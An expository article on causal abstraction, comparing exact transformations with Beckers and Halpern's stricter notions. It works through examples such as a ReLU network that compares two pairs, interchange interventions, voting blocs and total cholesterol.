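# When a High-Level Causal Model Is a Faithful Abstraction of a Low-Level System

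## Causal models, interventions and the maps between two levels

Causal abstraction is the study of how a simpler causal description of a system must relate to a more detailed one for the simpler one to be true of the system. Most complicated systems can be described at both levels, such as a gas by its molecules or by its temperature and pressure, and a running computer by its voltages or as a program sorting a list. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, start with human behavior, which a scientist can try to understand in terms of neurons firing or in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. The question is whether a causal model whose variables are beliefs and desires is a faithful abstraction of one whose variables are neurons, and what would make it one.

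The answer matters because people use simple models in place of detailed ones. A political scientist who models an election by voting blocs, another of Beckers and Halpern's examples, wants to know what a new advertisement would do without following every voter. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) describes the theory's aim as determining when a high-level model can safely act as a causal proxy for a low-level one. A simple model can fit everything a system has done so far and still wrongly predict what happens when somebody changes one of the system's parts, so the theory compares the two models by how they respond to changes.

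In 1961, Herbert Simon and Albert Ando were already writing about combining many small variables into a few large ones. The definitions now in use developed from those in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017). Researchers have since applied them to weather, brains, batteries, epidemics and artificial neural networks, according to *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025).

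### Variables, rules and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that sets its value from the values of others. Rubenstein and colleagues illustrate this with a room that has a window and two light bulbs. Each bulb has a variable that records whether it is shining, and another variable records whether there is light in the room. The last variable's rule is that there is light if either bulb shines or daylight comes through the window.

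Beckers and Halpern distinguish exogenous variables, which get their values from outside the model, from endogenous variables, which get theirs from the model's rules. Here, daylight and whatever determines whether each bulb is on are exogenous, while the bulbs and the light are endogenous. If no variable depends on itself, directly or through other variables, the exogenous values determine one complete state of the model, which can be found by applying the rules in order of dependence. A probability distribution over the exogenous values then determines a probability distribution over complete states.

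An intervention overrides a variable's rule, usually to hold the variable at a chosen value, and leaves every other rule unchanged. This is different from observing the value. Someone who sees that the room is dark can conclude that both bulbs are off, but holding the light variable at "dark" reveals nothing about the bulbs, because it doesn't affect them.

Rubenstein and colleagues want each intervention to represent something a person could do, at least hypothetically. Holding the first bulb at "off" might mean flipping its switch or unscrewing it. In their example room, nobody can reach the switch and the window has no curtains, so the model has four permitted interventions: leave everything alone, remove the first bulb, remove the second, or remove both. This list is part of the model because it determines which interventions' effects the model must predict correctly.

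A neural network is a causal model too. Its variables are its units, and each unit's value is a simple function of a weighted sum of earlier units. In Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues' treatment, nothing is random and there are no separate exogenous variables. The input units have default values, and feeding the network an input counts as an intervention on them.

### Two maps and two routes

Suppose a system has two models, a low-level model L with many variables and a high-level model H with few. Two maps connect them. The state map τ turns a state of L into a state of H. For a litre of gas, τ would take the motions of about 10²² molecules and return a temperature and a pressure. The intervention map ω maps an intervention on L to the corresponding intervention on H. For example, it would map a certain change in the motions of all the molecules to heating the gas.

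The requirement on these maps is easiest to picture as a square. Put a low-level intervention in the bottom left corner and the low-level state that it produces in the bottom right. Above the intervention, in the top left, goes its high-level counterpart, and in the top right goes a high-level state. There are two routes from the bottom left corner to the top right. One runs along the bottom and then up: carry out the low-level intervention, let the low-level rules run, and apply τ to whatever state results. The other runs up and then along the top: apply ω first, carry out the resulting high-level intervention, and let the high-level rules run. Interventional consistency means that both routes end at the same high-level state. In symbols, for a low-level intervention i,

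τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)),

where Run(Lᵢ) is the state that L reaches under i, and the right-hand side is the state that H reaches under ω(i). If the models involve chance, the two routes must end at the same probability distribution. When the equation holds for every permitted intervention, Rubenstein and colleagues call H an exact transformation of L.

When the high-level model is a faithful abstraction, a person can use it alone to predict the effects of interventions. For example, they can work out how heating a gas changes its pressure by calculating with temperature and pressure, without altering 10²² trajectories and averaging the result, because the two calculations are guaranteed to agree. Leaving the system alone counts as one of the interventions, so agreement about undisturbed behaviour is only one case of the requirement.

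The square can fail to close, and Rubenstein and colleagues give a medical example. Doctors once thought total cholesterol was an important variable for heart disease, and tested this with diets that raised or lowered it. Raising total cholesterol increased heart disease in some experiments and reduced it in others. The accepted explanation is that blood carries two types of cholesterol, low-density and high-density, with opposite effects on the heart. If one diet raises the low-density type and another raises the high-density type by the same amount, then along the bottom edge of the square the two diets lead to different rates of disease. Along the top edge, both diets are the same intervention on total cholesterol, so they must lead to the same rate. No rule for heart disease in the simpler model can match both results. Beckers and Halpern state the general lesson that modelers should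 not replace several variables with their sum if settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes.

Some low-level interventions have no high-level counterpart. Beckers and Halpern imagine 99 voters, in three groups of 33, who may see one, both or neither of two advertisements. The high-level model keeps each group's vote total and the winning side. Running an advertisement means the same thing at both levels. Forcing voter 3 to vote yes has no high-level counterpart, because the other 32 members of the group still vote as they please, so the intervention does not set the group's total to a particular value. Their model therefore permits interventions only on the advertisements.

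### A network that compares two pairs

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example small enough to work by hand, based on a task that psychologists use to test relational reasoning. A subject sees two pairs of objects, say two shapes and two faces, and has to judge whether both pairs show the same relation, which can be "same" or "different". The correct answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" if they match in only one. Humans and chimpanzees can do this task, but pigeons have not managed it.

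The high-level model has four inputs, A1 to A4, each 0 or 1. B1 is 1 when A1 = A2, B2 is 1 when A3 = A4, and the answer C is 1 when B1 = B2. Each of these three variables is 0 otherwise.

The low-level model is a network of thirteen units: four inputs x1 to x4, two layers of four hidden units, and an output Y. Every hidden unit and the output apply the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. The first hidden layer computes

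ReLU(x1 − x2), ReLU(x2 − x1), ReLU(x3 − x4), ReLU(x4 − x3).

At most one of the first two units can be above zero, and their sum is the size of the gap between x1 and x2. Call that a = |x1 − x2|. The last two units give b = |x3 − x4| in the same way. The second hidden layer then holds ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), a and b. The output adds the first two of these numbers and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others, which gives

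Y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b)).

Geiger, Harding and Icard print +0.99 in their matrix for this example. The plus sign must be an error, because it would make the output 1.98 when both pairs differ, and the network would get that case wrong. The larger network in Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, which this one simplifies, has the minus sign.

The state map copies each x into the corresponding A. It sets B1 to 1 when the two first-layer units for the first pair are equal, which happens when both are zero, and to 0 otherwise. It sets B2 in the same way from the other two units, and sets C to 1 when Y is at most 0. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the high-level model, so its four units are unmapped variables. The intervention map follows from the state map. Holding both first-layer units of the first pair at given values corresponds to holding B1 at the value the state map assigns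 to them. Holding only one of the two units corresponds to no intervention in the high-level model.

With inputs of 0 and 1, a and b can each only be 0 or 1, and there are four cases to check.

| a | b | Y | C read from Y | B1, B2 | C from the high-level rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |

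So the network gives the right answer on all sixteen inputs. But that covers only interventions on the inputs, and B1 and B2 are claims about what happens inside the network. Testing them requires an interchange intervention, which means running a system on one input while setting some internal part to the value it takes on another input.

The input to run is 0, 0, 1, 0. In the high-level model, the first pair matches and the second does not, so B1 = 1, B2 = 0 and C = 0. In the network, the first layer holds 0, 0, 1, 0, so a = 0, b = 1 and Y = 0.01, which the state map maps to C = 0. A second input, 1, 0, 0, 0, supplies the replacement value. On this input, B1 = 0 and the two first-layer units for the first pair hold 1 and 0.

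When we rerun the high-level model on 0, 0, 1, 0 but hold B1 at 0, its value from the second input, B2 is still 0. The two are now equal, so C changes to 1. When we rerun the network on the same input but hold the first two hidden units at 1 and 0, a and b both equal 1. The second layer becomes 0, 0, 1, 1, and the output is ReLU(0 − 1.98) = 0, which maps to C = 1 under the state map. Both routes around the square therefore give C = 1. This is the wrong answer for the input 0, 0, 1, 0, but it is the answer the high-level model predicts when the first comparison is set to false.

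No other swap breaks the match. a and b each stay at 0 or 1 whichever first-layer values an experimenter copies in from runs on 0/1 inputs, so the result is always one of the four rows above. This holds even when the experimenter replaces both pairs at once with values from two different inputs.

### Where the match ends

The units of the network can hold any real number, and nothing stops someone from feeding it larger ones. Extend the high-level model to match, so that A1 to A4 may be any numbers and B1 and B2 still record equality. Then try the input 200, 0, 1, 0. Both pairs differ, so the answer should be 1. But a = 200 and b = 1, which gives

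Y = ReLU(199 − 0.99 × 201) = ReLU(199 − 198.99) = 0.01,

and the state map reads this as 0, the wrong answer.

If a is the larger gap and b is not zero, the expression inside ReLU equals 0.01a − 1.99b, which is positive only when a is more than 199 times b. The network therefore still gives the right answer when both pairs differ and the larger gap is no more than 199 times the smaller. On 0/1 inputs the 0.99 term is unnecessary, because |a − b| alone would produce the same answers. The term is needed for inputs such as 3, 0, 1, 0, where both pairs differ but by unequal amounts.

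A coefficient closer to 1 moves the boundary outward but doesn't remove it. Geiger's *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)* includes runnable code for a larger version of the network, in which each object is a pair of numbers between −1 and 1, rounded to two decimal places. Gaps between such objects can differ in size by a factor of up to 400, which is too much for a coefficient of 0.99. The code uses 0.999999, which moves the boundary to a factor of almost two million. With this coefficient, the network scored 1.00 on both 100,000 ordinary examples and 2,048 interchange interventions.

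Interventions on the hidden units can also take the network outside the safe region. Suppose we set both first-layer units of the first pair to 1. No input produces that state, since x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 cannot both be positive. The units are equal, so the rule "equal units mean a matching pair" would give B1 = 1. But the later layers add the units, which has the same effect as a gap of 2. If the second pair matches, Y is 0.02 and C is 0, whereas the high-level model gives C = 1. The state map must therefore exclude such states. Geiger, Harding and Icard allow maps that are undefined for some states, and remark that this kind of abstraction concerns only internal values that occur on some input.

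The statement "this network compares the pairs" is therefore incomplete. It is true if the inputs are 0 or 1 and the internal values are ones those inputs can produce, but not if the inputs can be any size. Faithfulness is relative to a domain, so anyone who calls a high-level model faithful should state the inputs and interventions for which it holds.

### Same answers from different mechanisms

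Checking that the answers agree cannot replace the internal tests, because systems that work differently can give the same answers on this task. With 0/1 inputs, C is 1 exactly when an even number of the four inputs are 1. A device that counts the ones and checks whether the count is even gets all sixteen cases right without comparing any inputs. A device that compares A1 with A3 and A2 with A4 also gets them all right, so a perfect score does not even show which objects the system treats as a pair.

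Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit that makes the point more sharply. It has two internal variables, D1 and D2. D1 is 1 when A1 = A2, just like B1. D2 works out the whole answer in one step from all four inputs, and the output copies D2. Nothing depends on D1. An observer who recorded D1 on every input would find that it always equals B1, and might well conclude that the circuit uses the comparison. The swap from before shows otherwise. Run 0, 0, 1, 0 and replace D1 with its value from 1, 0, 0, 0: the output stays at 0, where the high-level model says it should change to 1. (A more elaborate map, which reads B2 off D1 and D2 together, does recover the three comparisons from this circuit. Whether such a map should count is a matter of dispute.)

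The Stanford AI Lab explains the same test with a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third. On 1, 3 and 5, the running total is then 4 and the output 9; on 4, 5 and 6, the running total is 9. If some internal state holds that total, copying its value from the second run into the first should change the first run's output from 9 to 9 + 5 = 14. A network that added the last two numbers first would give the same outputs when left alone, but its running totals would be 8 and 11, so the same swap would give 1 + 11 = 12.

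Explanation methods that use only a model's behaviour share this limit. One popular method, LIME, fits a simple model to a complicated model's outputs on inputs close to the case of interest. Its advocates consider it an advantage that LIME needs no access to the model's internals. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues object that LIME must therefore give identical explanations of two models that behave alike but work differently, so it cannot reveal the causal steps between input and output.

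Outside computing, the internal test may be impossible. *Reproducing Fine-Grained Intervention Effects in High-Level Urban Air Quality Models* (2026) deals with simplified models of city air that planners could use to judge interventions such as a low-emission zone. The zone changes emissions on certain roads but leaves the chemistry and dispersal of pollutants unchanged. Fitting the simple model to measurements makes it agree with the detailed model about what people observe, but not necessarily about the effects of the zone. The modellers cannot check the latter directly because they do not have the detailed model's results under intervention, so they have to argue for it from assumptions.

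*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) points out that when the low-level system is a neural network, the low-level model is perfectly known, since it is the network itself. An experimenter can read any unit and hold it at any value, as often as the computing budget allows. The hard part is deciding which maps to accept and which interventions to try.

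## The view that matching the effects of chosen interventions is enough

Rubenstein and colleagues take the most permissive view. They accept any pair of maps for which the square commutes, and they test only the interventions on the modeller's list. If the simple model gets the effects of every listed intervention right, they regard both models as sensible causal descriptions of one system and deny that there is a "correct" one.

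### The definition

The full definition is for models that involve chance. Let P_L^i be the distribution over the states of the low-level model L when somebody carries out intervention i, and let P_H^ω(i) be the distribution over the states of the high-level model H under the counterpart of i. Then H is an exact transformation of L if

τ(P_L^i) = P_H^ω(i) for every allowed low-level intervention i,

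and if ω is surjective and order-preserving.

The left-hand side is a pushforward, the distribution over high-level states that results from applying τ to a random low-level state. The probability of a high-level state is the sum of the probabilities of all the low-level states that τ maps to it. For example, two fair coins have four equally likely states. If τ counts the heads, the pushforward gives probability 1/4 to no heads, 1/2 to one and 1/4 to two.

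"Surjective" means that every intervention on the high-level list is the counterpart of at least one on the low-level list. If people can carry out the low-level interventions, they can also carry out the high-level ones. Several low-level interventions may share a counterpart, just as many different changes to the molecules of a gas amount to the same heating.

One intervention extends another if it adds changes without undoing any. For example, removing both light bulbs from a room extends removing only the first. ω is order-preserving if, whenever one low-level intervention extends another, its high-level counterpart extends the other's counterpart or is identical to it.

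Rubenstein and colleagues consider the order condition one of their core ideas, and they give an example of what can go wrong without it. Suppose X1 is always 1, X2 varies at random, and X3 is their sum plus some noise. The high-level model has a variable Y1 for the sum of X1 and X2, and a variable Y2 that copies X3. Holding X2 at 0 makes Y1 equal 1, and holding X1 at 0 as well makes Y1 equal 0. An ω that maps these interventions to "hold Y1 at 1" and "hold Y1 at 0" satisfies the equation. But the second low-level intervention adds to the first, while the two high-level interventions conflict because Y1 can't be held at both values. The order condition excludes this ω. It also ensures that an undisturbed low-level system corresponds to an undisturbed high-level one, as long as both lists of interventions include leaving the system alone.

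### What the definition covers

Modellers simplify by dropping variables, merging many variables into one, or replacing a process that unfolds over time with the state it settles into. Exact transformations are attractive mainly because one definition covers all of these seemingly unrelated simplifications. Rubenstein and colleagues prove conditions under which each is exact. They also prove that an exact transformation of an exact transformation is itself exact, so a modeller can simplify in stages.

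A modeller can always drop a variable that affects nothing else. In a model without cycles, the modeller can also drop any variable that no listed intervention touches. Suppose a switch controls a current and the current lights a lamp. If no listed intervention touches the current, the modeller can substitute the current's rule into the lamp's rule, so that the switch lights the lamp directly. The shorter model still gives the right result for flipping the switch or removing the lamp. If the list includes cutting the wire, the current has to stay in the model. Dropping a common cause of two variables makes the exogenous influences on them correlated, which this definition of a causal model permits but many others forbid.

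Their example of merging variables is averaging. Take two causes, X1 and X2, and two effects, Y1 and Y2, with the rule Y = AX, where A is the matrix [[1, 3], [2, 0]]. Then Y1 = X1 + 3X2 and Y2 = 2X1. A model with only two variables, the mean of the X's and the mean of the Y's, can be right here because each column of A sums to 3, so a unit of either X adds 3 to the total of the Y's. The total of the Y's is therefore three times the total of the X's, however that total is divided between X1 and X2, and the same is true of the means.

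Changing the 3 in the matrix to a 1 makes Y1 = X1 + X2 and leaves Y2 unchanged. A unit of X1 still adds 3 to the total, but a unit of X2 adds only 1. The table shows two interventions on the X's that have the same mean.

| X1, X2 | Mean of X | Y1, Y2 with the first matrix | Mean of Y | Y1, Y2 with the second matrix | Mean of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 2 | 10, 2 | 6 | 4, 2 | 3 |
| 4, 0 | 2 | 4, 8 | 6 | 4, 8 | 6 |

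With the first matrix, the individual Y's differ a lot between the two interventions, but their mean doesn't. The rule "the mean of Y is three times the mean of X" is exact. With the second matrix, setting the mean of X to 2 sometimes makes the mean of Y 3 and sometimes 6. A model of the means has a single rule for what follows when the mean of X is 2, so no such model can be right. A model that uses total cholesterol fails for the same reason.

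In general, a linear model of the means is exact if every column of A has the same sum. With n causes, m effects and column sum a, the slope is an/m, which is 3 × 2/2 = 3 here. Beckers and Halpern give this formula, but Rubenstein and colleagues print a/m, an algebra error that would give a slope of 1.5. The permitted interventions set all the X's at once, all the Y's at once, or both. Setting X1 alone is not permitted, because the mean would still depend on the value of X2.

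Suppose a process updates x and y in steps, where the new x is half the old y plus 3, and the new y is half the old x. Starting from 0 and 0, the pair moves to 3 and 0, then 3 and 1.5, then 3.75 and 1.5, and settles at 4 and 2. The equilibrium model keeps only two rules, x = y/2 + 3 and y = x/2. If y is held at 6 throughout, the process settles at x = 6, and the equilibrium rule also gives 6/2 + 3 = 6. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that the two models agree in this way for linear processes in which the noise stays the same over time and each step brings any two states closer together. The interventions must hold a variable at one value throughout, because switching y back and forth between 0 and 1, for example, would leave the process without an equilibrium for τ to return.

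In the equilibrium model, x and y depend on each other, so its rules are hard to read as a sequence of events. The step-by-step model has no such loop because each value depends only on earlier ones. The result therefore explains how a causal model with a cycle can accurately describe a system without one.

### Unrelated models that pass

Beckers and Halpern agree that an abstraction should ignore inessential differences, but they think this definition ignores far too many. Their first counterexample uses two unrelated models, say one of a thermostat and one of an election. Each model's list of chosen interventions contains only the option of leaving the system alone, and each model's exogenous variables take one setting with probability 1, so each model is certain to be in one particular state. Let τ map every state of the thermostat to the one certain state of the election. The pushforward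 then puts probability 1 on that state, as does the election model, so the election model is an exact transformation of the thermostat model. The same argument works in the other direction.

That example depends on there being almost no interventions and almost no randomness. Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, describe a case with plenty of both. An alarm responds to earthquakes and to smoke, each of which occurs with probability 1/2. A separate coin flip adds noise. On heads the alarm does what it should, and on tails it does the opposite. The high-level model merges earthquake and smoke into one variable, "disaster", which is 1 if either occurs.

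The obvious high-level model has an arrow from disaster to alarm, and it is an exact transformation. A model without the arrow, in which the alarm rings at random half the time, is also one. In the detailed system the alarm also rings half the time, whether or not there is a disaster, because the fair coin flip hides the connection. The model without the arrow therefore gets the right distribution for every intervention on a broad list that includes causing an earthquake, causing smoke, setting both, and forcing the alarm on or off.

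Beckers and Halpern address this kind of problem by requiring that, for every probability distribution over the low-level exogenous variables, there be a high-level distribution that produces a match. They call the result a uniform transformation. The square must then commute for each setting of the exogenous variables, not just on average. When the coin lands heads, the detailed alarm is silent without a disaster and rings with one, but the alarm in the model without the arrow does the same thing in both cases, so that model fails. The voting model with its two advertisements meets the requirement.

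Uniformity does not exclude pairs like the thermostat and the election, although Beckers and Halpern say it does. If τ maps everything to one state, the pushforward is the same for every low-level distribution, and the election model can match it by keeping its exogenous variables at their original setting. A condition that Beckers and Halpern add later, that τ must reach every high-level state, does exclude the pair.

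They require τ to reach every high-level state because of a different example. Any model can be enlarged by adding a switch that influences every other variable. When the switch is on, the variables follow their old rules, and when it is off, they follow any rules we like. If τ copies the original state and adds "switch on", then without the requirement the enlarged model counts as a high-level version of the original, even though it has more detail and its "switch off" rules are arbitrary. The requirement rules this out because no state of the original system corresponds to "switch off".

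The freedom to choose ω causes a separate problem. Beckers and Halpern describe two models with the same two variables, which we can call a switch and a lamp. The lamp copies the switch in one model and is unconnected to it in the other. The allowed interventions set the switch in the connected model, but in the unconnected model they can only set both variables together, to the same value. Let τ leave every state as it is, and let ω match "set the switch to on" with "set both to on", and likewise for off. Matched interventions then produce the same state, so each model is an exact transformation of the other, and even a uniform one. Yet only one model contains a causal connection between the variables, and neither is a simpler description of the other.

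Both lists in this example omit the option of doing nothing. If it is added, the connected model no longer counts as a uniform transformation of the unconnected one, because an unconnected switch and lamp can disagree. But the unconnected model still counts as a transformation of the connected one if its two exogenous variables always happen to agree. So the odd choice of lists is not the only problem.

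The remedy is to derive ω from τ. A low-level intervention leaves possible only the low-level states that have the values it sets, and τ maps these to a set of high-level states. If some high-level intervention leaves exactly that set possible, it is the counterpart. Otherwise there is none. In the voting model, forcing all 33 members of a group to vote yes leaves only a group total of 33, so the counterpart is holding the total at 33. Forcing only voter 3 to vote yes leaves totals from 1 to 33 possible. No intervention on the total leaves exactly that range, so there is no counterpart. For the switch and the lamp, τ maps each state to itself, so the derived ω maps each intervention to itself. Setting only the switch in one model must therefore correspond to setting only the switch in the other, where the lamp does not respond.

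*Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) also notes that exact transformations need a separately chosen ω. In its own framework, the map between the two levels also determines how the effects of interventions carry over. Beckers and Halpern define a series of stricter notions, ending with constructive abstraction, in which each high-level variable has its own separate group of low-level variables. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* still uses the original notion, exact transformations, for concrete interventions such as holding a variable at a particular value, where many low-level interventions can achieve the same high-level one. It also reports that there is no consensus on which notion of abstraction suits which situation.

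### How much the list of interventions can excuse

Defenders of exact transformations can reply that the list of interventions reflects the model's purpose. Rubenstein and colleagues stress that none of their own examples would be exact with a larger list. Beckers and Halpern themselves describe the list as the interventions "that we care about for some reason or other". On this reading, a model built to compare advertisements is not defective because it leaves out voter 3. Some restriction is necessary, since requiring a counterpart for every low-level intervention would rule out nearly every simplification.

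The reply works fairly well for the switch and the lamp. Beckers and Halpern concede that there is "in fact no problem" for the allowed interventions. Someone who can only ever set the two together will never make a wrong prediction by assuming that a wire connects them. They go wrong when they read the arrow in the usual way, as a claim that flipping the switch alone would change the lamp. The allowed interventions don't include flipping the switch alone, so the match provides no evidence about its effect. The definition is therefore defensible, but "H is an exact transformation of L" means little to someone who doesn't know which interventions are allowed.

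This view does less well when the list of permitted interventions is very short. Suppose that in the alarm example the only permitted intervention is to leave the system alone. All eight combinations of earthquake, smoke and alarm are equally likely, and Xia and Bareinboim show that several absurd maps then pass. Under one of them, the high-level alarm is on exactly when there is smoke, and there is a disaster unless there is an earthquake and the low-level alarm is silent. Any map passes if it sends three of the eight states to "disaster, no alarm", three to "disaster, alarm", and one each to the two remaining high-level states. There are 1,120 such maps, and only one of them assigns the states according to what the labels mean.

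With that list, the definition requires only agreement with the frequencies of an undisturbed system, which the earlier examples showed to be too little. It still calls all 1,120 maps exact, even if, as a defender might reasonably say, someone with no interventions in mind has no use for a causal model. Rubenstein and colleagues acknowledge that they give no criterion for choosing among exact transformations. The definition also lets a modeller choose the list after finding out for which interventions the square closes. What people can do in practice limits that choice for a room or an election, but hardly limits it for a neural network, because an experimenter can hold any unit at any value.

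The reply does not help with the alarm that has the full list, because that list already includes every intervention with a clear counterpart, and the model without the arrow predicts the right distribution for each one. The example does rely on a coincidence. If the noise reversed the alarm 40% of the time instead of 50%, the alarm would ring in 60% of disasters and 40% of other cases, and the model without the arrow would fail. That model is also a good guide for someone deciding whether to buy the 50% alarm, because an alarm that rings half the time whether or not there is a disaster is worthless.

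The model goes wrong on single occasions. Suppose there was a fire last night, and the alarm rang. Would it have rung without the fire? In the detailed system, the coin must have landed heads, so the alarm would have been silent without the fire. The model without the arrow implies that it would have rung anyway. This is a counterfactual question, about what would have happened on one occasion if something had been different. Rubenstein and colleagues leave such questions for future work. Their definition is enough for predicting how often something will happen under a listed intervention. But we can use a model to determine whether the fire set off the alarm last night only if it matches the detailed system in each setting of the exogenous variables, as Beckers and Halpern require.

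## The view that the map must respect the parts of the system

Beckers and Halpern remove the freedoms that exact transformations leave to the modeller one at a time, in four definitions.

### Four definitions, each stricter than the one before

| Definition | What it adds | A case it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform transformation | The models must match in every setting of the exogenous variables | The alarm model without an arrow |
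| τ-abstraction | τ determines ω and reaches every high-level state | The connected and unconnected switch and lamp |
| Strong abstraction | The modeller can no longer choose the list of interventions | The energy of a falling object, below |
| Constructive abstraction | Each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables | Two sensors with a selector, below |

Beckers and Halpern prove that a uniform transformation always comes with a third map, τ_U, from the low-level exogenous settings to the high-level ones. For every exogenous setting u and every permitted intervention i,

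τ(L(u, i)) = H(τ_U(u), ω(i)),

where L(u, i) is the state that L reaches from u under i, and H(τ_U(u), ω(i)) is the corresponding state of H. The same τ_U(u) has to work for all the interventions. A model cannot assume that a coin landed heads when it predicts the effect of one intervention and tails when it predicts the effect of another.

A τ-abstraction also derives ω from τ, by the rule under which forcing voter 3 to vote yes had no counterpart. In symbols, holding low-level variables X at the values x counts as holding high-level variables Y at the values y only if

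τ({low-level states with X = x}) = {high-level states with Y = y}.

If τ reached only some of the high-level states with Y = y, the low-level intervention would be restricting other high-level variables too.

The modeller can still leave inconvenient interventions off the low-level list. Beckers and Halpern give the example of an object with a velocity v, a height h and a mass m. The high-level model has only its kinetic energy, ½mv², and its potential energy, 9.81mh. Changing the mass from 1 to 2 while leaving the velocity and height alone doubles both energies. But with the mass fixed at 2, every combination of energies is still possible, because some velocity and height would produce it. By the rule above, the high-level counterpart is to do nothing, which does not double the energies.

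A modeller who wants a τ-abstraction can forbid changes to the mass alone and permit only interventions that set all three quantities. Strong abstraction rules this out. It requires the abstraction to hold for every low-level intervention that has a high-level counterpart, and every possible high-level intervention must be the counterpart of some low-level one. This is a drawback, because Beckers and Halpern themselves call the energy model with the restricted set of interventions "sensible and useful".

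The second requirement fails in their example of a grid of 100 × 100 black and white pixels. The high-level model records how many pixels are black in the upper half and how many in the left half. Holding the upper count at 3,000 requires fixing all 5,000 upper pixels, because any free pixel could change the count. Half of those pixels are also in the left half, so the left count can then vary only within a range of 2,500. No intervention on the pixels can set the upper count and leave the left count as free as it is in the high-level model. A model with a single count, of the black pixels in the two halves together, does qualify as a strong abstraction.

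Overlapping parts also create a mismatch in a smaller example. Let Y1 be 1 if X1 or X3 is 1, and let Y2 be 1 if X2 or X3 is 1. Holding X3 at 0 leaves all four combinations of Y1 and Y2 possible, so its high-level counterpart is to do nothing. But if X3 was the only one of the three X variables equal to 1, holding it at 0 changes both Y1 and Y2 from 1 to 0, while doing nothing would leave them at 1.

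Constructive abstraction forbids such overlaps. For a high-level model with n variables, the modeller divides the low-level variables into n + 1 groups that don't overlap. The first n groups each determine one high-level variable, and the last, which may be empty, contains the variables that the high-level model leaves out. The high-level model must also be a strong abstraction. The state map for the network that compares two pairs had this form. Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstractions to be the most common kind in practice. All three simplifications that Rubenstein and colleagues discuss are constructive.

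### What separate groups provide

The best argument for this view is that a constructive abstraction assigns each high-level variable to a specific part of the system. Anyone who claims that a brain contains a variable for thirst must name a group of neurons and say how its activity determines the level of thirst. Somebody else can then change the activity of those neurons and check whether this has the effects that changing thirst should have. Under a looser definition, the variable might be spread over the whole brain and overlap with every other variable, and there might be no way to change it alone.

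*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* states this advantage more generally, using category theory, the mathematics of processes and how they combine. It treats each model as a source of answers to queries, such as "how are the outputs distributed, given the inputs, if we hold this variable fixed?" An abstraction pairs the queries of the two models and requires that their answers agree once τ has translated states from one level to the other. (In categorical terms, τ is then a natural transformation.) Most definitions in use are special cases, which differ in the queries they cover and in the direction of the pairing.

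An upward abstraction, such as an exact transformation, maps low-level queries to high-level ones. It matches specific interventions one by one, such as "make these 20 voters vote yes and those 13 vote no", so it can contain odd matches. A downward abstraction, such as a constructive abstraction, maps high-level queries to low-level ones. For example, "hold the first group's vote total at some value" corresponds to "hold the votes of these 33 people at some values", and the same 33 people must be used for every total. Filling in specific values turns a constructive abstraction into an upward one, so the constructive abstraction provides everything that the list of matched interventions does.

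The same paper's "strong abstraction" is a weaker condition than Beckers and Halpern's, because it still lets the modeller choose the low-level interventions. The paper also introduces mechanism-level abstraction, which is stricter than all of their definitions. Constructive abstraction requires the two models to agree about the effects of interventions, but mechanism-level abstraction also requires each high-level rule to match a particular set of low-level rules. It is still an open question how many ordinary examples satisfy this definition.

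### Every way of setting a variable must have the same effect

A constructive abstraction also guarantees that all the low-level ways of setting a high-level variable to a given value have the same high-level effect. For example, there are 573,166,440 ways to choose which 20 of a group's 33 voters vote yes, and they all produce the same overall result because the result depends only on the total.

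Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, call this requirement the abstract invariance condition. Suppose τ maps two low-level states to the same high-level state, and the low-level rules are applied once to each with the same exogenous values. The condition holds if τ always maps the two results to the same high-level values, so that the information τ discards makes no difference to anything the high-level model describes.

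Total cholesterol violates the condition. Setting it to 200 is ambiguous, because 150 units of the low-density type (LDL) and 50 of the high-density type (HDL) add up to 200, and so do 110 and 90. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, work through a version with invented numbers in which LDL and HDL can each be low or high.

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease |
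|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

In an imaginary population, 20% of people have high HDL and, independently, 40% have high LDL, which makes the overall risk about 48%. Setting everyone's total cholesterol to medium could cut that risk to 10% or raise it to 80%.

A randomised trial wouldn't reveal the problem. If the trial uses a drug that produces medium cholesterol by raising HDL, the measured risk will be 10%, and the data won't show that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol would give a risk of 80%. Spirtes and Scheines consider it misleading to report either figure alone. They would accept the full range of possible effects, an average weighted by the probability of each combination, or the answer "can't tell".

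Exact transformations must also meet the same-effect condition for whatever interventions the modeller permits, which is why total cholesterol failed under the looser view too. But a modeller could make it meet the condition by permitting only diets that keep HDL low, since a low total would then always mean a 40% risk and a medium total an 80% risk. Constructive abstraction rules this out because it requires the condition to hold for every combination of HDL and LDL.

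Reversing the arrow doesn't help. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues, for a similar example with continuous quantities, that "total cholesterol causes heart disease" and "heart disease causes total cholesterol" are both invalid models, and suggests that perhaps no causal graph of these two variables is adequate. A modeller also can't put LDL, HDL and their total in one ordinary causal model, because it would let someone hold LDL at 100, HDL at 50 and the total at 200, which is arithmetically impossible. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) extends causal models so that a modeller can rule out such combinations. The extension also needs a new kind of intervention that disconnects a variable from its rule.

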